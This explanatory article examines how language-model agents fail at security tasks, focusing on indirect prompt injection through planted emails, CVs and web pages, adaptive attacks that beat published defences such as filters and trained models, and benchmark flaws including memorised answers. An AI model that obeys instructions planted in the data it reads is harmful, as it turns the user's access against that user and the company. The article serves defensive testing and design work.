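# Capability limits and structural limits of language models in security work

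## What capability limits and structural limits are

Companies use language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to read mail, review code and search software for flaws. The models fail at this work in different ways. A *capability limit* is a failure that shrinks as developers build larger models of the same kind, train them longer or give them more computing time per answer. A *structural limit* is a failure that persists however capable the model becomes, until someone changes the task, the model's design or the surrounding system. A *training limit* falls between the two and is a failure that developers can remove with targeted training but not by increasing the model's size alone.

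The difference matters in security work because a company that mistakes a structural limit for a capability limit will leave a vulnerability unfixed while it waits for a better model.

### From next-token prediction to an agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. It works the same way whether the output is a summary, a line of code or a command. Developers set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, by running it on a very large amount of text and adjusting them where it predicts badly. Further training then shapes its behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

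Scaling means using more parameters, more data, or more computation, either during training or when the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Performance improves in fairly regular ways as these quantities grow, and researchers call these patterns scaling laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

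An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Software around the model finds each tool call in the model's output, runs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next round of prediction. Suppose a company sets up an agent that can search and read its email, open attachments, look up customer records and send replies. When an employee asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail and answer routine messages, the software combines that request, the company's standing instructions and the messages into one long input.

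Anyone who knows the company's address can put text into that input. If a stranger's message contains an instruction to forward a contract, and the agent follows it as if it came from the employee, the stranger has carried out an *indirect prompt injection*. In 2025, Microsoft listed an email attack of this type on its own Copilot assistant in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

Researchers measure the danger by the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed, and the result depends heavily on what they count. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest against a simulated email assistant, with 839 participants who knew which defences they faced. Fewer than 1% of some 371,000 submissions in the main phase got past the defences and made the assistant send the required email. But when the defence on one of the levels was a text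 classifier, a filter that scans messages for signs of injection, 60% of the teams that attempted the level eventually beat it. Teams that beat this classifier needed on average 89 tries before their first success, compared with 506 against a second language model acting as judge.

The gap between the two counts comes mostly from repeated attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 63% when *p* = 1% and *k* = 100. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some scenarios resist every attempt, so the formula only roughly shows how quickly a small success rate per attempt becomes a large one per scenario.

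### Failures that better models or better training remove

The email agent's most ordinary failure involves no attacker. A dispute with a customer runs to sixty messages over three weeks, and the agent loses track of which offer still stands and confirms a price that the company had withdrawn. This is a capability limit. Everything the agent needed was in the mailbox, and a careful clerk would have got it right. Bengio and colleagues report that agents often lose their place as tasks grow longer, and that a pop-up on a website can be enough to derail one. In the software tests they cite, the best systems in 2025 completed half of the tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The failure counts as a capability limit because the length of task that agents complete at a given success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months.

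Shrinking is not vanishing, of course. An agent that succeeds four times in five still sends a wrong reply to every fifth customer.

A training limit appears when an assistant obeys a blunt command in a message, even though the command has nothing to do with the company's business. In ordinary text, compliance tends to follow a request, and a larger model may just predict that compliance better, so there is no strong reason to expect size alone to fix the failure. Developers address it by training the model on examples in which the correct response ignores commands inside the data. Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way, let through fewer than 5% of the attacks in existing benchmarks, which tend to rely on fixed templates.

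Abdelnabi and colleagues then replayed human-written attacks from their contest, and 32% succeeded against the same model. The training had dealt with the familiar form of the failure but left much of the rest unfixed. Of the replayed attacks, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o, which lacked that training, and 22.8% against the newer GPT-5, which had a generous allowance of thinking time. Abdelnabi and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive rather than causal because the models also differ in architecture, data and safety training, so greater capability may not explain the drop. A single failure can have capability, training and structural causes, and a falling success rate is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

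### Where structural limits come from

Some structural limits come from the task. Suppose a supplier's email carries a small program and the employee asks the agent whether the program could ever do harm. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm answers such questions correctly for every possible program, a result known as undecidability, although a particular program may still be easy to judge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that these limits on finding vulnerabilities "persist even when applying AI".

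Missing information is the more common problem in an office. Suppose a message from a supplier's real email account asks the company to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have taken over the email account and sent exactly the message the supplier would have sent. If the honest and fraudulent requests are identical in everything the agent can see, the model approves both with the same probability *q*. It errs with probability *q* on the fraudulent request and 1 − *q* on the honest one, so the two error rates add up to 1 however large the model is. A phone call to the supplier can settle the question because it provides information that isn't in the mailbox.

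The model's design is a different source of limits. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the mechanism formally: for a prompt *p* and user data *d*, the model evaluates *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The data *d* can contain instructions of its own. Developers can mark where the data begins, but the marks are more tokens in the same string, and whether the model follows them depends on what it has learned. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls such models "inherently confusable" for this reason. Unlike in the bank account example, the necessary information exists here, since the company's mail server has a record that the planted instruction came from outside, but the model's design has no way to enforce that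 distinction.

A clean separation would not solve the whole problem, because real emails are full of legitimate instructions. The employee may well want the agent to act on a request such as "Send the signed form to Anna by Friday." Abdelnabi and colleagues found that text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the first-phase attacks that triggered the email tool. They suggest that defences instead check whom an instruction addresses and whether the action fits what the user asked for. Part of the email agent's problem therefore comes from the task itself, which requires it to act on what strangers write.

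The remaining source of limits is the opponent. Ordinary errors occur at random, so an average describes them well. An *adaptive attacker* studies the defence first and then picks the input on which it does worst. A filter that stops 99% of last month's attacks may stop none of the attacks this person sends today. The contest gives some idea of the effect. In its second phase, the organisers blocked close variants of earlier attacks, and the original text classifier caught 42.5% of the new attacks, down from 60.4% in the first phase.

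Some defences held up better. The judge model fell only from 99.4% to 96.5%, and a detector that reads the model's internal activations improved. In the second phase, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences stacked. That is evidence for stacking, but it comes from five weeks of attempts by a limited number of teams, and a success rate over any set of past attacks does not limit how well the next attacker will do. Better models do not obviously favour the defender, since attackers can use them too. The same researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks without refining any, and 90 worked against the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

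### Persistent does not mean permanent

The telephone network once had the same problem as the email agent. It carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the network. The problem lasted until AT&T redesigned its switches, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, sent commands over a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. The limit was structural under the old design, and the redesign removed it.

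A limit that comes from a model's design could disappear in a model that keeps instructions and data apart, or stop mattering in a system that gives the agent nothing dangerous to do. No redesign of the model can remove a limit that comes from undecidability, so the task itself has to change. The company might accept only programs written in a restricted form, or allow the agent to answer "don't know".

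Conversely, poor *elicitation* can look like a structural limit unless someone tests for it. Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to perform at its best. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems, which looks like a failure that scale makes worse. Requiring short answers reversed the order, which showed that the larger models already had the ability and standard prompts had hidden it.

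### What to do about each kind

The company can reasonably wait for the next model before trying the agent again on the muddled sixty-message dispute. Until then, it can keep the agent on short exchanges and have a clerk check the long ones. For blunt commands, it should look for a model whose developer has trained against them, and ask how that model performed against people who adapted their attacks rather than against a fixed list.

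Defending against planted instructions requires rebuilding the agent. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then draft a reply but not open the customer records. The company loses some convenience, but the case for the restriction is strong because its agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, describes a working assumption among practitioners that nothing the model itself does can make that combination safe. Removing one of the three helps but does not guarantee safety. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that researchers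 have already shown attacks that work with only two.

The company may also decide to let the agent sort the mail but not handle payments, if even a rare successful attack would cost more than the agent saves. Treating every failure as structural does harm too, because the company will take useful powers away from its agent to prevent mistakes that the next model would not have made.

### "Structural", "fundamental" and "inherent" in published work

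Published work rarely separates capability limits from structural limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, from November 2025, describes five limitations, including hallucination (stating invented facts fluently) and fragile retrieval, as "inherent to the design and deployment" of language models. It traces them to computability, finite information and sample constraints. The paper uses "fundamental" for all of these, although more data can ease a shortage of samples but cannot resolve an undecidable question.

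*Beyond guardrails*, an August 2026 post by the software vendor Red Hat, says there is "very little difference" in how models treat instructions and other input, and within two sentences claims that models "lack the structural ability" to identify the context of text. The first claim describes a difference of degree, which training might change, but the second makes the limit sound permanent.

Hedges also get lost when the press reports on a source. In December 2025 David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that older injection attacks can be, and CyberScoop reported the problem as "impossible to eliminate entirely". The stronger wording has some basis in the post, because David C argues elsewhere in it, without the "may", that the risk can't be mitigated.

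## How to test which kind of limit a failure shows

Suppose the company's email agent obeyed planted instructions in 12% of tests last year and 6% this year. The vendor may have built a larger model, trained it against injections or put a filter in front of it. The testers may also have reused attacks that the vendor already knew. What the company can infer about next year's model depends heavily on which of these caused the drop. To separate these causes, a tester has to change one factor and keep the others the same.

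### A series of models that differ only in size

A developer can test for a capability limit by training several models in the same way at different sizes and giving all of them the same tasks. Researchers then fit a curve to the error rates:

*e*(*N*) = floor + *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

*N* is the amount of training computation, *a* is the error above the floor when *N* = 1, and *b* sets how quickly the error above the floor shrinks as *N* grows. The *floor* is the error rate that the curve approaches but does not pass. If the floor is zero, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−*b*), and the failure is a capability limit. If the floor is above zero, part of the failure remains no matter how much training computation the developer adds.

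Two such curves can be very hard to tell apart over the range that anyone has measured. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Training computation | Error, floor of 10% | Error, floor of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 28% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 13.75% | 13.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 11.9% | 9.6% |

In the middle column, the part of the error above the floor halves at every step, from 30 points to 15, 7.5 and 3.75, while in the right-hand column the whole error shrinks by 30% at every step. The two columns show almost the same error for the largest existing model, but the next model would err 11.9% of the time in the middle column and 9.6% in the right-hand column, and the one after that 10.9% and 6.7%.

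For the earlier points, dividing each error by the one before it gives 0.63, 0.70 and 0.79 in the series with a floor, and 0.70 every time in the series without one. A ratio that rises towards 1 suggests a floor, but the measurements have to be precise enough to detect the rise. With 500 test cases, the 95% margin on an error rate near 10% is about 2.6 points either way, which is more than the gap between the two forecasts. Reducing the margin to 1.1 points takes about 3,000 cases.

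The series also needs the same kinds of data and the same further training at every size. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describe a public contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated deployments. They found little connection between a model's robustness and its size or capability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Two small models of similar ability, o3-mini and o4-mini, differed a good deal in robustness.

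Size may still have an effect. The 22 models came from eight companies, and even models from the same company can differ in their data and safety training. Those differences could hide an effect of size or look like one.

Even a clean series of models with a clear error floor doesn't show what causes the floor. The remaining errors come from something that stayed the same at every size, possibly the training recipe. The natural next step is to test a second series with training aimed at the failure. If the floor drops, at least part of it was a training limit.

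### When the answer key is wrong

The marking can produce a floor by itself. If a share *f* of the test cases reject correct answers, a model with a true error rate of *e*(*N*) gets a measured error rate of

*f* + (1 − *f*) · *e*(*N*)

and this levels off at *f* even when the true error goes to zero.

One well-documented case comes from ordinary programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass hidden tests. Over six months the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looks as if scores were nearing a limit.

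OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to check whether failures came from the models or the problems. The audit covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

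Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set. A model that wrote a correct fix every time, but could not guess the unstated details that the tests check, would score about 84%. Its scaling curve would flatten at a 16% error rate, which an observer could easily mistake for a limit of language models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where the research organisation publishes its own runs of the benchmark, is now labelled "Flawed", but it gives an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty.

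The 16% figure is rough. OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 struggled with, so the rest may contain more faults, and some of the flawed problems are extremely hard rather than impossible. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail the tests.

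Benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities can go wrong in the same way. If the answer key lists only 90 of the 100 real flaws in a program, a model that finds all 100 will be marked as raising ten false alarms, however large it is.

### When the test imitates progress

The same benchmark also overstated models' abilities. Its problems and solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three reproduced the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

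A leak of this kind can make a flat failure curve fall. A larger model, or one trained on more recent data, may have memorized more answers, and across a series of model sizes this looks just like a shrinking capability limit. Testers can guard against such leaks by using new, unpublished problems.

Lenient marking has a similar effect. OpenAI at first recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some had tests that were too strict, as before, and others had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken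 tasks.

Attack tests can also be too weak to expose a model's limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a test in which an automated attacker gets up to 200 attempts to hijack an agent that operates a computer. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, the attacker's success rate was 0.0% even without safeguards. Anthropic concludes that the model has saturated the test and that the test needs stronger attacks. In a similar test on coding tasks, the success rate against the same model in the same mode was 10% at 200 attempts.

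The computer test was probably small as well. Every rate Anthropic gives for 200 attempts is a multiple of 1/14 (28.6% is 4/14 and 85.7% is 12/14), which suggests about 14 scenarios. If that is right, the 95% confidence upper bound on the true rate is about 19% even when the measured rate is zero.

### Getting the best out of a model first

A model can fail because evaluators made a poor attempt at getting it to succeed, so they have to rule this out before calling the failure a limit. Even a hundred failures prove only that this much effort was not enough, since a single success would prove that the model can do the task.

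In the brevity experiment, requiring shorter answers reversed the order of large and small models. The software around the model can matter as much as the prompt. In February 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt its set-up for SWE-bench Verified, with better tools and environments and new limits on how much text a model may process. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Anyone comparing an old model's score under the old set-up with a new model's score under the new one would wrongly credit the new model with the whole difference.

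When Anthropic tests for catastrophic risks, it uses several snapshots of a model from different points in training. Some of them have had no safety training, because a refusal can look like an inability. Anthropic runs the best snapshots with and without extended thinking, gives agents repeated tries, and counts the highest score from any snapshot. This makes sense when the danger is underestimating a model, but a company that wants to know how its email agent will behave in use should test the version it will run.

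When a test compares models of different sizes, the tester should put equal effort into each one. If they spend a week tuning prompts on the largest model and use the same prompts on the others, the differences in results partly reflect the tuning. The prompts also shouldn't give away part of the answer. A model that finds a vulnerability only after the prompt names the faulty file has solved an easier task than the one being tested.

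No amount of elicitation can prove that a model lacks an ability, but a tester can increase the elicitation effort in steps and report where the gains stopped. A failure that persists through several steps is much more likely to reflect a limit than one seen only with a single default prompt.

### What repeated attempts add up to

The easiest way for an attacker to get more out of a method is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

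Late in 2025 Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 that can be used to check the formula. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest described by Zou and colleagues, measured these rates with attacks collected from expert testers. Willison (2025) reproduces the figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*.

| Attempts | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Measured |
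|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula's predictions are slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows the same pattern. Its rate at one attempt is 12.5%, from which the formula predicts 74% at ten attempts, but the measured rate is 60.7%.

Differences in difficulty between scenarios can explain the gap. The 4.7% is an average across scenarios, but the formula holds only within a single scenario, where *p* has one value. Once an attempt succeeds in an easy scenario, further attempts there add nothing to the count, and a scenario that resists every attempt never adds to it. Because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* rises steeply for small *p* and then levels off, averaging it across unequal scenarios always gives less than applying it to the average *p*.

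A simple mixture model comes close to the measurements. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The expected share of scenarios with at least one success is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, by which point the curve has stopped rising.

The data also fit a mixture in which no scenario is safe. If 55% of the scenarios give way to 8.4% of attempts and the other 45% to 0.2%, the expected rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 33% and 63%. That matches the data about as well as the first mixture, in which the remaining 37% are safe. At 1,000 attempts, the first mixture still gives 63%, but the second gives 94%. So a curve that seems to level off at 100 attempts does not show that any scenario is safe. Similar attacks may also tend to fail together, which would lower the measured rates for a different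 reason.

Other tests confirm that attack success rates can differ greatly between scenarios. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 8.3% of runs overall but in 60% of runs on one scenario, where attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 7%. The 60% and 7% figures are each based on few runs, but their 95% intervals (36% to 80% and 1% to 30%) do not overlap. A company whose use resembles that scenario learns very little from the 8.3% average.

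Single-attempt rates have fallen since then. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on another benchmark. A smaller *p* means that an attacker needs more attempts, but a program can make them with little effort. A published rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts allowed is also given.

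### An attacker who adapts

The formula describes an attacker who learns nothing between attempts, so a good test also needs an attacker who learns. Jain and colleagues changed only the number of rounds, keeping the scenarios, models and scoring the same. The attacking model succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases with its first message, and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds in which it could read the defender's replies.

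Part of that rise comes from repetition alone. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent tries, even if the attacker learns nothing between them. To isolate the effect of adapting, a tester would have to give a second attacker 15 tries but no feedback.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The developers of Meta SecAlign, for instance, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks with planted attacks. On the same benchmark's fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues themselves measured rates as low as 1%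 for the defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Under adaptive attack the picture was very different:

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
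| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scans text with a separate filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret test task | every case tested |
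| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Meta SecAlign has now been tested in three ways. Its developers found an attack success rate of 2%, Abdelnabi and colleagues found 32% when they replayed attacks from their contest, and Nasr and colleagues found 96% with attacks aimed at this defence. The tasks differed, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the rate was highest when the attacker targeted this defence.

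Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why fixed lists of attacks mislead. First, developers often use known attacks to build a defence, and the public collections are small, so a defence can stop the listed attacks without stopping many others. Second, an attack can be phrased in endless ways, so real attacks will differ from those on the list. In their experience, a defence that stops almost every attack on a public benchmark is often one of the easiest to defeat.

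An automated adaptive attacker can still be too weak. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in the same scenarios. In these shared cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people together succeeded 100% of the time. When a defence survives an adaptive attack, the testers have only failed, in the paper's words, "to prove that the defense is broken".

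The high rates came from attackers who had plenty of computing power and, against the filters, could see the detector's confidence score, which an outsider sending email would normally not get. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The results show that these 12 defences do not remove the failure, but they do not rule out that other training could. In image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way, whereas generating new attacks during training gave meaningful robustness against the kinds of attack that the training covered. Some of the limits that look structural in the table could therefore be training limits.

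### Strengthening both sides at once

Even an adaptive test can flatter a new model if the attacker is last year's, so a tester should upgrade both sides and compare all the pairings. In this invented example, the odds of a successful attack depend only on the gap in strength between attacker and defender:

| | Last year's defender | This year's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacker | 30% | 10% |
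| This year's attacker | 62% | 30% |

The company faced last year's attackers with last year's model and faces this year's attackers with this year's model, and its risk has stayed at 30%. If the risk stays there over several generations, the limit is structural and comes from the opponent. If it falls, defenders are gaining faster than attackers, and better models help even though both sides have them. Testing the old and new defenders against the same attacker doesn't show this. The new defender does much better whichever attacker the tester picks, so the failure looks like a capability limit.

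Jain and colleagues filled in a table of this type with three leading models as attackers and three as defenders. All of the models were recent, so the results do not show how the balance changes from one generation to the next. The experiment also shows that relying on a single attacker is risky, since the three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

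Zou and colleagues found that attacks that succeed against more robust models tend to work on weaker ones. A tester who develops attacks only against an old, weak model will get a poor idea of what a serious attacker could do to a new, more robust one.

Neither experiment shows how much effort real attackers will spend. The 30% in the invented table is based on equal budgets in both years, and the risk would go up if attempts became cheaper, even if the balance between the models stayed the same.

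### Supplying the missing information

The model's failure on the fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank account was different, because the model had no way to determine who had sent the request. A tester can confirm this by supplying the missing fact. The tester adds the result of a phone call to the supplier in half the cases and an irrelevant note of the same length in the other half, since any added text can change a model's behavior. If the errors disappear only in the cases with the phone call result, the model could do the reasoning but lacked the fact.

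A tester could run the same experiment with the hidden function name in SWE-bench Verified by adding `get_annotation` to the problem description and counting how many more solutions pass. Leaked data has already produced a rough version of this result. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they had the extra information the tests required.

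A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to use the fact or may have received it in an unhelpful form. Spotlighting gives the email agent information it lacks by marking which text to trust, yet adaptive attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time. That suggests the main problem is how the model treats labelled text rather than a missing label, although a different way of marking the text might work better.

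The fact also has to reach the model by a route the attacker does not control. If the result of the phone call arrives as another email, the attacker can write that email too, and the experiment will show an improvement that disappears in real use.

### Changing the model and the system separately

Companies usually upgrade the model and its surroundings together, so they cannot tell which change helped. A two-by-two design tests the old and new models in both the old and new surroundings. Anthropic published figures that fit this design in a November 2025 post about its browser extension. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the rates are shares of the attacks that the agent encountered.

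| | Model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

Changing only the model cuts the rate by 42%, and adding only the safeguards cuts it by 86%. If each change removed the same share of attacks with or without the other, the two together would leave 13.8% × 0.58 × 0.145, or about 1.2%. Anthropic measured 1.4%, so the changes seem to work nearly independently. The difference between 2.0% with only the safeguards and 1.4% with both changes could be chance, given the 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure, so the post does not show that a company with the improved safeguards would gain from the newer model.

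The change of model and the safeguards both helped, but the safeguards helped considerably more. The failure would look like a capability or training limit if only the change of model had helped, and structural, at least across these two models, if only the safeguards had.

The design cannot separate the factors behind either change. Opus 4.5 is the more capable model, but Anthropic also rewarded it in training for refusing injected instructions, so the 42% reduction combines the effects of capability and training. Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 both had a rate of 13.8%. The effect of the safeguards also depends on their version, since the earlier one lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

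Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of the same type in *OpenART Arena*. They attacked all 75 combinations of five models and 15 agent programs (the software that runs a model's tool calls). The choice of model accounted for 73.6% of the variation in attack success and the choice of program for 25.2%.

Some of the apparent safety came from low capability. The program with the lowest attack success rate, a coding agent called Aider, also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, 71% compared with an average of 87%. An agent that gets stuck early may never reach the step at which an attack would do harm. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much the program added after accounting for the model and the completion rate, and its share fell to 7.6%.

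These shares describe only the differences between the 75 combinations, so they don't prove that the model matters most and the system little. The attacks succeeded 85% of the time on average. A weakness that all the combinations have, such as taking in instructions and data as one stream of text, could be behind most of those successes and still add nothing to the differences. To measure its effect, the experiment would need a system built without it, and the 15 programs did not include one like CaMeL, a research design that fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text comes in.

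## Instructions and data in one stream of text

Adaptive attacks can show that a particular defence fails, but showing that every defence must fail requires an argument from how language models work. The best-known such argument is David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The post explains why the fix that software engineers use against SQL injection is not available for language models.

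### How databases keep commands and values apart

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the company's website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

This fails when a customer is called O'Brien, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database then reads the name as `O` and tries to interpret the rest as part of the command. O'Brien only gets an error message, but an attacker who types SQL after the apostrophe can get the database to run it, and may be able to read or change everything stored there.

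A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the value separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The database parses this text, meaning that it works out the grammatical structure, and settles what operation it will perform. Only then does the program supply the name. The database compares the name with those in the table but never parses it, so an apostrophe is just an apostrophe. If *q* is the command and *v* the value, then

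operation(*q*, *v*) = operation(*q*) for every *v*

The value affects which rows the database returns, but not which operation it performs. This defence works even if nobody recognises the attack or has seen one like it.

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but only because a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears that companies are about to repeat that decade by building language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

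### Why a language model has no placeholder

A language model has no step that parses a command and closes it to further input, because an employee's request and a stranger's email go through the same next-token prediction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model processes it as more text that changes the probabilities of the next token.

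The developer can't simply cut off the CV's influence either, because the model has to interpret the CV to score it, just as it has to interpret an email to summarise it. A database, by contrast, can use a name without interpreting it, because it only has to compare strings.

David C therefore suggests that developers treat prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem rather than as code injection. A confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the person asking it for something and misuses them on that person's behalf. For example, an office print server that can open every file in the company might print a payroll document for a visitor because the server itself has access. This is easy to fix by having the server check the visitor's permissions instead of its own.

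The email agent is also a deputy, since it has the employee's access and a stranger can use that access through it. But the fix for the print server depends on knowing who made each request, which is possible because the server gets requests one at a time from identified users. The agent's tool call is computed from the whole input, and nothing in the output records whether the employee's sentence or the stranger's caused it, so there is no requester whose permissions the software could check. This makes the model what David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy".

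### What the argument proves

David C concludes only that total mitigation "may never" come, and his premise is about current models. Total mitigation is also a high standard, which parameterised queries meet because they work for any value someone could type.

The argument rules out a guarantee for models of the current design. Let *P*(*a* | *p* ‖ *d*) be the probability that the agent takes a harmful action *a* given the prompt *p* and the untrusted data *d*. A guarantee would have to keep this probability below some small limit for every possible *d*, and nothing in the design does this. Training lowers the probability for data that resembles the training examples, and perhaps for much other data, but nobody can check every *d*.

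The failure rate could still fall, because it depends on what the model has learned. A model with no enforced boundary between instructions and data might fail against one attack in two or one in ten million, and the NCSC's premise would be true in either case. The premise therefore cannot explain why one model resists attacks better than another, and it is compatible with the falling attack success rates that developers have reported for leading agents. The failure rate may largely reflect a training limit, though the missing guarantee is a structural one.

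A small chance of failure isn't always a problem in security. Each guess at a random 128-bit encryption key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, and mathematics limits the guesser's chances whatever they try. For a language model, the company has only a record of past attacks, which doesn't limit the chance that a new attack will succeed. The NCSC argument is strongest as a point about what a company can know, rather than about how often models fail.

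Consistent with this reading, David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and to work out the worst that could happen.

### The comparison with human fraud victims

People have no enforced boundary between instructions and data either. A clerk reads a manager's note and a swindler's letter with the same eyes and brain. Companies still let clerks open the mail because clerks can learn to spot fraud.

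Two weeks after the NCSC post, OpenAI made this comparison for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI wants users to be able to trust the agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

OpenAI trained a second language model, by trial and error, to attack its agent. This attacker can test an idea in a simulator, see how the agent reasons and acts, and revise the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI released a retrained model, but its post doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the retraining.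 OpenAI also concedes that deterministic guarantees are "challenging".

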